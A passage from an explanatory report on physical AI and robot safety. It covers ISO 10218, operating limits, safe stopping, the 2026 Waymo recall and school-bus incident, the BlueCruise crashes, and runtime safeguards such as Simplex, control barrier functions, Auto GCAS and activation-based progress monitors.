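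Uber and Volvo both knew that the car's factory braking system was off, so more tests would not have solved the problem. Somebody had to ask what replaced it and keep the car off the road if the only replacement was a single driver. Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time. Its head of operations did the job as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

Most warehouse arms have no safety driver, so the findings about attention apply mainly to robots that somebody supervises. Conflicts over a shared brake or radar band can happen on any machine that combines products from two companies.

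### What manufacturers and integrators owe under ISO 10218

ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the safety work for industrial robots between the manufacturer and the integrator. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) treats a robot as "partly completed machinery". It requires the manufacturer to build in safety functions such as an emergency stop and speed monitoring, measure the robot's stopping time and distance, and supply a handbook. The manufacturer must also consider the robot's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Whoever designs the application is responsible for dangers that come from a particular job, such as welding.

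Part 2, also from ISO (2025), covers that work. It distinguishes the robot from the robot system, which adds the gripper or other tool and its sensors, and from the robot application, which adds the objects the robot handles, its task program and the surrounding machinery. The integrator assesses the risks of the complete application and validates it. Part 2 has separate clauses on the payload setting, the position of the tool's working point, the minimum distances for safeguards, and which machines each emergency stop controls. These clauses cover several of the ways the conveyor arm could go wrong.

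The 2025 edition moves the emphasis from the robot system to the application, because the danger depends on the job. ISO contrasts handling a small hot bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues. For the same reason, neither part uses the term "collaborative robot" for a robot that shares space with people. The manufacturer can provide functions that limit force or keep a distance, but only an application can be validated as collaborative. The integrator then gives the user a handbook that explains the whole installation, its intended use and its limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

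### What the standards leave open

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Work on it therefore began well before Google announced RT-2 in 2023, and machine learning is not listed among the main changes to either part. A robot with a learned controller still needs a working emergency stop and speed limits. With a conventional task program, an integrator can run the program and check the movements that the arm will repeat. But a vision-language-action model may produce a new movement for every image and instruction, so nobody can check them all in advance.

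This leaves the integrator to decide how many trials are enough and how much the scenes should vary. Li and colleagues report that the industry is unsure what evidence is acceptable, who is liable and which duties continue after release. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) traces the problem to frameworks designed for controlled surroundings and deterministic systems, which respond to the same input in the same way. Research may not fill the gap soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

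ISO 10218 also does not cover workplaces open to the public or the dangers of a robot moving around on a mobile platform. The standard can therefore cover what a humanoid's arms do in a factory but not how it walks. The other ISO standards did not cover robots that balance either, although companies were already using them. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by Britain's standards body, BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

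The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would put completion around mid-2028. The standard covers only the robot, and ISO plans a separate second part on integration. The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the power can make such a robot fall on the person who pressed it, so the integrator has to find another safe way to stop the robot, without a dedicated standard to follow.

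## What happens when a machine reaches the edge of its operating limits?

An integrator approves a machine for certain conditions, but the machine will eventually meet others. For example, fog may settle over a car that its developer tested in clear air, or a worker may prop open the gate to a robot's fenced area. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the list of conditions under which its developer designed it to work. For road vehicles, SAE International, an engineering association whose terms US regulators have adopted, includes weather, location, time of day and certain traffic and road features in the ODD.

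Each operating condition on the list has to be measurable, such as "visibility of at least 60 metres" instead of "good visibility", which people can argue about. The list also has to state what the machine does when a condition no longer holds.

### Limits for a car

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work through the ODD of a car that parks itself:

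1. They list what the car must be able to do and which conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun, among other things.
2. They take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object, and trace its causes with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that could produce it.
3. They give each condition a unit and divide it into bands.
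4. They use simulated runs to find out where safe operation ends.

The table shows some of their bands. The limits and responses are invented.

| Condition | Bands in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance | Limit | Response outside the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain per hour | Light below 0.25 cm, moderate below 0.77 cm, heavy above that | No heavy rain | Finish parking at walking pace and accept no new cars |
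| Visibility in fog | Five bands, from over 1,610 metres to under 60 metres | At least 60 metres | Take the nearest free space |
| Speed | Low below 31 km/h, medium up to 60 km/h, high above that | Low | Brake until the speed is back in the low band |

In the last step, a learning algorithm derived if-then rules from the simulated runs. The published rules show why an engineer has to check such limits. Under certain light and visibility, one rule puts the car outside its limits above 43.8 km/h. Under the same conditions, another rule puts it inside them above 56.6 km/h if no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. A car driving at 60 km/h in light rain therefore matches one rule that permits it and one that forbids it. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules permit driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbid it when visibility is better. Nobody would write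 such a limit by hand, and the rules probably fit patterns in the simulated runs that have little to do with safety.

### Limits for a robot

The warehouse robot with the 1.0-metre protective field needs limits too, because at 2 metres per second it can't stop in time for somebody walking towards it. The limits have to satisfy

vt + v²/(2μg) + w(t + v/(μg)) ≤ 1.0

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, as before, and the last is the distance the person walks while the robot stops. With a walking speed w of 1.6 metres per second and the measured delay t of 0.25 seconds, the robot's highest safe speed v is 0.99 metres per second on a dry floor (μ = 0.6) and 0.66 on a wet one (μ = 0.3). The developer rounds these speeds down to leave a margin.

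*Illustrative operating limits with invented figures*

| Condition | Limit | How the robot checks it | Response outside the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People nearby | 0.9 m/s, or up to 2 m/s in dry aisles closed to people | Sensors on the aisle gates | Slow to 0.9 m/s when a gate opens |
| Floor grip | Friction of at least 0.6 | Wheel slip during braking | Slow to 0.6 m/s; below 0.3, stop and call staff |
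| Load | At most 30 kg | Scale in the platform | Stay at the loading station |
| Scanner | Clean lens | Test reading of a fixed marker at the charger | Stay at the charger |
| Task | Carrying closed boxes between marked stations | List of permitted commands | Reject the command and report it |

The last row matters most for robots that run on general models. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the ODD from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks without a defined range of uses. A robot that accepts any spoken instruction raises the same problem, even if its developer has measured the floor, lighting and load perfectly.

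### How limits fail

Operating limits can fail in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

| Failure | Example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer sets the limit wrongly | The robot may drive at 2 m/s among people | Recalculate the limit |
| The machine leaves the limit without detecting it | The robot measures grip only when it brakes, and drives onto a puddle at full speed | Add a sensor for water |
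| The machine detects the departure but responds badly | The robot stops on the wet floor and blocks a fire exit | Choose a different place to stop |

A better water sensor would not help a robot whose speed limit is wrong. Investigators therefore need to know what the limit was, what the machine detected and what it did next.

### Detecting the edge

The most direct way to detect that a machine has left its operating limits is to check each condition, for example with a rain sensor, a thermometer or a map of closed roads. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to list.

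A developer can also add a program that looks for unfamiliar inputs. It reduces each camera image to a set of numbers, compares them with those from the training images and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It can pick up things that nobody listed, but unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A new poster on the warehouse wall may set off the alarm, while a puddle that looks like polished floor may not.

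Another method is to estimate how uncertain the model is. A developer might train several copies of an object detector and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. But copies trained in the same simulator can all make the same mistake. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine the model's uncertainty with measured conditions. Their network of linked probabilities uses the current rain, fog and light to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. If a detector reported high confidence during thick fog, the network would then give it a lower chance of being correct than its own output suggests.

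All these methods need a threshold, and a more sensitive one misses fewer departures from the operating limits but raises more false alarms. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 trips a month and goes outside its limits on 10 of them.

*Illustrative calculation*

| Threshold | Departures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive: catches 99% of departures, false alarm on 2% of normal trips | 9.9 of 10 | 200 | 5% |
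| Less sensitive: catches 80%, false alarm on 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 10 | 44% |

The sensitive setting looks safer, but staff who find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 will probably stop checking.

Ford faced this choice with BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver watches the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), Ford designed the system's cruise control not to slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and Ford worried that braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Above that speed, the driver or a separate emergency braking system must brake for such a vehicle, and the emergency system needs a high level of confidence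 before it acts. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed at night.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

The minimal risk condition is the stable state a system moves to when it cannot safely continue its task. Stopping is usually enough for a slow, wheeled robot in an empty aisle, but for other machines, stopping can itself cause an accident.

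A humanoid robot that loses power can fall over. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and it is leaning by one degree when the power fails, it reaches the floor in about 1.6 seconds, assuming it topples like a stiff pole. Someone standing next to it has little time to move away.

A robot arm that stops while holding a load leaves it hanging over whatever is below. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can create risks, and recommends that staff approve in advance a safe way for the robot to end the action. To test this plan, staff should withdraw the robot's permission to act at random moments, because a test that always interrupts it between tasks would miss the moments when it is holding something. They should compare what the robot does with the plan and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the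 motors.

A car that stops in traffic depends on other drivers to notice it, and it can get in the way of emergency responders. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a Waymo robotaxi.

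*Illustrative alternatives to an immediate stop*

| Machine | Safer way out | What still has to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid in mid-step | Finish the step, then kneel | Power and balance control |
| Arm holding a load | Lower the load onto the nearest support, then lock the joints | Gripper and position sensors |
| Car in a traffic lane | Slow down, signal and drive to the shoulder | Steering and a view of the next lane |

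The last column is the difficult part. A car with a failed camera may be unable to reach the shoulder, so the developer needs a ranked list of alternatives, with stopping in the lane near the bottom. Pulling over must also be safe for others. Khlaaf gives a suitable example of a requirement, which is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force someone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 m/s².

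### The construction-zone recall of 2026

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles with driverless software capable of using freeways. It reported the recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). There were no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

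| Date in 2026 | What happened | Change to the operating limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, until it could find and address the causes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software | From 25 June, Waymo began to allow freeway driving again |

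In Phoenix, the cars did not detect that they had left their operating limits, because they did not recognise the closures. The Bay Area events are harder to classify, because Waymo states that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone and drove in anyway, the fault lay in its response, and better recognition alone would not have corrected it. The update addresses both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more priority over other hazards, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one.

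Software that runs on a whole fleet can repeat one mistake many times in a day, as these clusters of five and seven entries suggest. But a company can also narrow the whole fleet's operating limits at once. Waymo took its cars off the freeways while it worked on the fault, and they kept serving riders on surface streets. A developer who doesn't yet know how to repair a detector can still keep the machine away from conditions in which the detector fails.

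But the restriction has to last until the repair covers the whole problem, and the April measures did not prevent the entries in May. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so Waymo could have learned of them without relying on the cars' cameras. It has since changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones.

The narrower limits were temporary. Waymo announced that it would resume freeway driving across its service area, "including areas with construction", Gizmodo reports. Freeway trips returned gradually, starting in Phoenix, after a pause of about six weeks, according to EVwire. Waymo's filing includes no figures for how often the new software recognises a closure, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the wider limits are justified.

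### The school bus in Austin

The June update also allows more remote assistance when a car enters a construction zone. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless machine. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company uses it when a car meets a situation it can't handle on its own. An event in Austin, Texas, shows that the remote person can also make a situation worse.

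At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, but nobody crashed.

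The NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026 as preliminary and subject to change, before it had determined a probable cause. Its account omits what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and how much weight the car's software gave to the answer. The event is also one of a longer series of failures around school buses. Waymo issued a recall over these failures in December 2025, and regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

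Waymo classes its software as SAE Level 4, which means that within its limits the car should handle all the driving and bring itself to a safe stop without human help. In Austin the car had recognised enough to stop itself, and it posed no danger to the pupils while it stood still. It moved only after the agent answered. Waiting another minute would have done little harm, so the software could have required more evidence before driving on, such as a second agent's opinion or a clear view of the stop arms folding in.

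Nobody outside the companies can calculate how common such errors are without the number of requests and the number of wrong answers. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all of them refused to disclose how often those staff step in, School Bus Fleet reports. Connection delays varied widely between the companies, and each set its own threshold for an unsafe delay. Markey also found that a substantial share of Waymo's remote workforce had no US driving licence and that only Waymo had remote staff overseas, though the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan.

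### Two BlueCruise crashes

The two crashes in the NTSB's BlueCruise report show that having a driver in the car is not always enough to prevent a crash, even though the driver has a full view of the road, a brake pedal and no connection delay.

In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E drove at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit and hit a stopped car, pushing it into a second one. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither the Ford drivers nor the software braked or steered before impact. In each case, the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle, although in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit the barriers.

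In findings published in March 2026, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen, probably for navigation. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and was likely using a phone, which makes that crash weaker evidence about ordinary drivers.

Ford installed a camera that tracks the driver's eyes to detect inattention. The system warns drivers after they look away from the road for five seconds, in which time a car at 75 mph travels about 170 metres. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for at most one second in total, and the system classed him as attentive. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He had received two warnings, the second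 one eight seconds before impact.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter rule. It asks for a warning when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Investigators put a test driver in the Philadelphia driver's position, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

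The NTSB also criticised BlueCruise's operating limits, though it praised Ford for using software to restrict hands-free driving to mapped highways. BlueCruise remained available in work zones with reduced speed limits, and drivers could switch off emergency braking while using it. Even the optional speed-limit function let them set a speed 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on, adapt the permitted speed to the road and detect repeated short glances away from the road.

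The loss of attention that was foreseeable in Tempe also appears in research the NTSB cites. Drivers did more unrelated activities when they used a manufacturer's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than when they used its older one. In a survey of owners of partly automated cars, all of which required constant supervision, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer.

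### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information about both the scene and the machine's limits. Ford's manual warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but it did not mention that at speeds above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. The NTSB did not consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor in either crash, so a better manual might not have prevented them, but drivers could have learned from it when their attention mattered most. A remote agent needs current images from more than one angle, and a question that allows "I can't tell" as an answer.

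For a remote supervisor to prevent harm, the connection delay, the time the person needs to understand the scene and the time the machine needs to respond must also add up to less than the time before harm occurs. If they total 3.5 seconds, a car at 75 mph covers about 117 metres in that time. The warehouse robot, at 0.9 metres per second, covers more than 3 metres, three times the length of its protective field. A remote supervisor can therefore help decide what either machine does after it has stopped, but can't prevent a sudden collision.

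The number of agents also matters. If a power cut stops 300 cars at once and each of 20 agents needs a minute per car, the last car waits 15 minutes. An operator who plans staffing around an average day will have too few agents when one cause affects the whole fleet.

Agents' training should cover the local rules and the machine's typical mistakes, and include practice with rare cases. A school bus with its lights on is easy to recognise in a classroom, but harder to recognise after hours of requests about parked vans. Operators could mix recorded cases with known answers into normal work and measure how often agents get them wrong. This would also provide the error rate missing from the public record.

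The authority to stop a machine or set it moving again should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Any worker near the warehouse robot should be able to stop it, because an unnecessary stop there does little harm. Only a trained person who has checked the aisle should be able to restart it after a safety stop. The Austin car needed a similar rule, under which one person's answer could keep it waiting but could not by itself send it past a school bus.

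Human supervision suits a wheeled robot that can wait safely for an answer when it reaches its operating limits. It suits a humanoid in mid-step much less, because the robot may fall before anyone has looked at the screen. The humanoid's protection has to be built into the machine, including automatic filters that block a dangerous action before the motors carry it out.

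## Can a runtime safeguard stop an unsafe action in time?

A runtime safeguard sits between the learned model and the motors. Its main advantage is simplicity, because an engineer can check a rule such as "slow down when someone is near" but not every movement the model might produce. How well the rule protects people depends on how fast the machine applies it and how accurately it locates them.

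### The time budget

The warehouse robot moves at 0.9 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6, so the gap between them closes at 2.5 metres per second until the brakes act. The table splits the robot's 0.25-second delay into parts, then adds the braking.

*Illustrative time budget with invented figures*

| Step | Time | Gap used up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scanner detects the person | 0.05 s | 12.5 cm |
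| The computer decides to brake | 0.10 s | 25.0 cm |
| The command reaches the brakes | 0.03 s | 7.5 cm |
| The brakes engage | 0.07 s | 17.5 cm |
| The robot brakes to a standstill | 0.15 s | 31.3 cm |
| Total | 0.40 s | 93.8 cm |

The scanner's protective field reaches 1.0 metre ahead, so the robot stops with 6 centimetres to spare. Doubling the braking force would shorten the stopping distance by 16 centimetres, while halving the delays before braking would shorten it by 31.

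A slow safeguard can use up this budget by itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision it should prevent. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that a large model took 0.55 seconds each time it judged a robot's progress from video. If the warehouse robot waited for that model before braking, instead of deciding in 0.10 seconds, the person would get another 1.1 metres closer.

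Safeguards that only calculate distances are much faster. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one that took no more than 2.2 milliseconds in 99 percent of steps. On the same laptop processor, the robot's model took 177 milliseconds to produce each batch of ten actions. The safeguard checks every action just before the robot carries it out, so it can respond to something that moved after the model received its last image.

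### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring turns the time budget into a rule. The robot keeps comparing its measured distance from a person with the distance it needs to stop:

S = w(t + T) + vt + B + C + Z

Here w is the person's walking speed, t the delay before the brakes act, T the braking time, v the robot's speed and B its braking distance. C allows for a body part that the sensor detects late, such as an outstretched arm, and Z for errors in the measured positions. When the person is closer than S, the robot either stops or slows down until S is no greater than the distance between them.

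With a measurement error of 10 centimetres and C set to zero, the warehouse robot on a dry floor needs 0.78 metres at 0.5 metres per second, 1.11 metres at 1 metre per second and 1.88 metres at 2 metres per second. A longer-range scanner would therefore let the robot drive fast while people are far away and slow down gradually as they approach.

The formula also shows a mistake in the robot's operating limits. The limit of 0.9 metres per second near people leaves 6 centimetres to spare but does not allow for measurement error. If the scanner can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the limit has to come down to 0.84 metres per second.

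The method guarantees that the robot stops before the person reaches it only if the sensor detects everyone, the brakes perform as they did in the tests, and nobody moves faster than w. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the time this robot needs to stop, which is more than the length of the protective field. Standing still must also be safe in itself, which it may not be for a humanoid in mid-step.

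### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also pair a complex controller that they can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, credit the Simplex architecture with pioneering this idea, and the broader name for it is runtime assurance. With a learned model as the complex controller, it works like this:

1. The model proposes the next command.
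2. A monitor predicts where the machine will be after one more cycle of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The model gets control back only when the machine is well inside the safe region, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

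The warehouse robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a shelf in a closed aisle. Its simple controller brakes in a straight line and needs 0.84 metres to stop on a dry floor. If the monitor runs every tenth of a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. When the shelf is 0.95 metres away, the robot can still stop, but the monitor has to switch to the simple controller now because only 0.75 metres would remain at the next check. A monitor that checked only whether the robot was safe at that moment would switch too late.

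The guarantee is unusually strong because it holds whatever the model proposes. Engineers can replace the model with a worse one and the robot still won't hit the shelf. But the guarantee depends on engineers being right about the robot's position, its movement during the next cycle, and what the simple controller can do. On the wet floor the robot needs 1.18 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a dry floor hands over control too late.

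### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safeguard of this kind, has saved lives since it entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. The complex controller in this case is a human pilot, who may faint under high g-forces, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

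The system intervenes late by design. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have good reason to switch off a system that kept pulling them up unnecessarily.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a training flight, and video from the aircraft's head-up display shows the recovery. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft and announced that Israel would install it on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three saved F-22s.

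The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, and estimates that the collision avoidance system can prevent 98 percent of them. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA, so neither is a neutral judge of it. A count of saves also isn't enough to calculate a success rate, which requires knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent and how often it pulled up needlessly. Even so, the saved pilots are much better evidence that a runtime safeguard can act in time than any laboratory test of a robot.

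Auto GCAS's record may not transfer to robots, because avoiding the ground is an easier task in several ways. Mountains don't move and are already on the map, and climbing is nearly always safe. A robot has to touch things to be useful, so its safeguard must tell wanted contact from unwanted contact, whereas an aircraft in mid-flight only has to avoid touching the ground. Auto GCAS also took nearly three decades of research.

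This kind of safeguard transfers best to robot hazards that, like a mountain, stay in one place and can be mapped by the operator. The edge of a loading dock is one example, and a warehouse robot can avoid it by stopping. A worker who steps out from behind a pallet is moving and isn't on the map, and the robot can't rely on stopping to avoid a collision.

### Control barrier functions

The simple controller takes over completely, but a robot often needs only a small correction. A control barrier function limits an action gradually as the machine approaches danger. The engineer first defines a number, h, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot that should stay half a metre from people,

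h = d − 0.5 m

where d is the distance to the nearest person. The engineer then requires that the approach speed never exceed h × 1/s. In general form the rule is dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, and in this example α is 1/s.

If a person stands 1.5 metres away, h is 1.0 metre and the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. The filter reduces the model's proposed speed to 1.0 if it is 1.4 metres per second, but leaves it unchanged if it is 0.6. A robot that always uses the full permitted speed will be 0.87 metres from the person after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three. It keeps slowing down and never crosses the half-metre boundary.

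A robot arm can move in many directions, so its filter searches for the permitted movement closest to the one the model proposed. The arm may then detour around the obstacle instead of approaching it more slowly.

Agarwal lists the conditions under which the mathematical guarantee holds. The machine must start in a safe state and respond continuously, its measurements of positions and shapes must be exact, the hazard must stay still, and a permitted action must always exist.

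The last condition can fail when people move. If the person 1.5 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second to keep the approach speed at 1.0. If a shelf blocks its retreat, the robot has no permitted action. The engineer must decide beforehand what the filter does in that case. Agarwal's research filter lets the model's original action through and logs the event, which is acceptable in a laboratory but would be a poor choice next to people. A filter in a product should hand over to a simple controller that brings the machine to its minimal risk condition.

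An inexact measurement is more dangerous because the filter's arithmetic is still correct, so nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Suppose the person is 0.9 metres away, but the camera measures 1.5. The safe limit is 0.4 metres per second, yet the filter permits 1.0. If the camera image has frozen, the measured distance never changes, and the robot hits the person after 0.9 seconds, still moving at 1.0 metres per second. If the image is live but every distance is 60 centimetres too long, the robot slows down as it approaches and touches the person after 2.3 seconds at 0.1 metres per second.

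### When two safeguards share a camera

To address this, an integrator might add a second safeguard, such as a model that judges from the camera image whether the proposed action is safe. Both safeguards use the same camera, so a pallet blocking it would make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who heads a company in this field, describes a warehouse robot whose outdated map omits a pallet. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle where that pallet stands. A check on the instruction passes it because "move to the target pallet" is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. At 1.2 metres per second, with braking of 1.6 m/s², a delay of 0.25 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop, but only 0.8 metres is certain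 to be clear. Several checks approved the movement without testing whether the map was still accurate.

The effect on the numbers is large. Assume that a distance filter and an image checker each miss 1 percent of dangers.

*Illustrative calculation*

| Situation | Dangers that both miss | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two are independent | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A blocked camera causes a tenth of the filter's misses and always blinds the checker | 0.1% + 0.9% × 1% = 0.109% | 1 in 900 |
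| The same, but the checker misses only 0.1% when its view is clear | 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.1% = 0.101% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same as the second row, but the camera is blocked half as often | 0.05% + 0.9% × 1% = 0.059% | 1 in 1,700 |

Halving the time that the camera is blocked nearly halves the number of missed dangers, while making the checker ten times better when its view is clear hardly reduces it. A developer who tests the two safeguards separately will measure a miss rate of 1 percent for each, and may multiply the two rates without noticing that both safeguards depend on the same camera. A test that blocks the camera while both are running would expose the problem in an afternoon.

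Adding a different kind of sensor helps with some causes of failure. A laser scanner still measures distance when glare ruins the camera image, but a pallet can block both if they sit side by side. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant parts can also share software, communication, calibration or power. For example, two cameras calibrated with the same faulty tool will give the same wrong distance.

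A ceiling camera can see behind a pallet that blocks a robot's view. Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, a safety framework announced in June 2026, includes software that extends a robot's perception with external cameras (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). Its first user is Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for factories and warehouses. External cameras depend on a network and synchronized clocks, so the robot needs a lower speed limit when the connection drops.

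The robot can also slow down whenever its view is blocked. A cautious version of the safety check permits an action only if it would be safe in every situation the evidence leaves open. If the hidden area begins 0.9 metres ahead, the robot acts as though someone were standing at its edge, and the barrier rule limits its speed to 0.4 metres per second. This slows the robot's work in a cluttered warehouse. It also works only if the robot can tell that its view is blocked, which is much harder when the image has frozen than when a pallet is in front of the lens.

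Stanford Law School adds physical restrictions on the workspace to these remedies. A fence protects people even if every sensor on the robot is wrong. But people and robots can then no longer share the space, which is often the reason for buying a mobile robot.

### Monitors that judge the model's behaviour

Distance checks need a hazard that somebody has defined. Learned monitors look for signs that the robot is failing at its task, whatever the cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues built one for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model:

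1. They fed recordings of successful tasks to the model and saved its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action.
2. They labelled each moment with the share of the task still to do, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.
3. They fitted a simple formula that estimates this share from the activations.
4. While the robot works, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that normally remains at that time.
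5. If the robot lags too far behind, the monitor raises an alarm.

For example, if a task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If an estimated 80 percent remains at that point, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and a monitor with a 25-point threshold raises the alarm.

The calculation takes only 0.026 milliseconds because the model has already computed the activations. But the monitor guarantees nothing about any single action. Its detection rate holds for tasks and conditions like those in the test, and it can raise an alarm only after the robot falls behind schedule. If the arm swings into someone's face while the task is on schedule, nothing triggers the alarm.

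Whether a safeguard can stop an unsafe action in time also depends on what the model can detect. On a real robot arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored monitors by how often a moment of failure gets a higher alarm score than a normal moment, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their monitor averaged 0.78 over six tasks but scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. They suspect that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the model's activations. With only 20 runs per task, these scores are unstable, and versions of the monitor that had never trained on pouring scored 0.84 on it. Still, a monitor that reads the model's activations is a weak defence against failures the model doesn't detect.

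### What tests on robot models found

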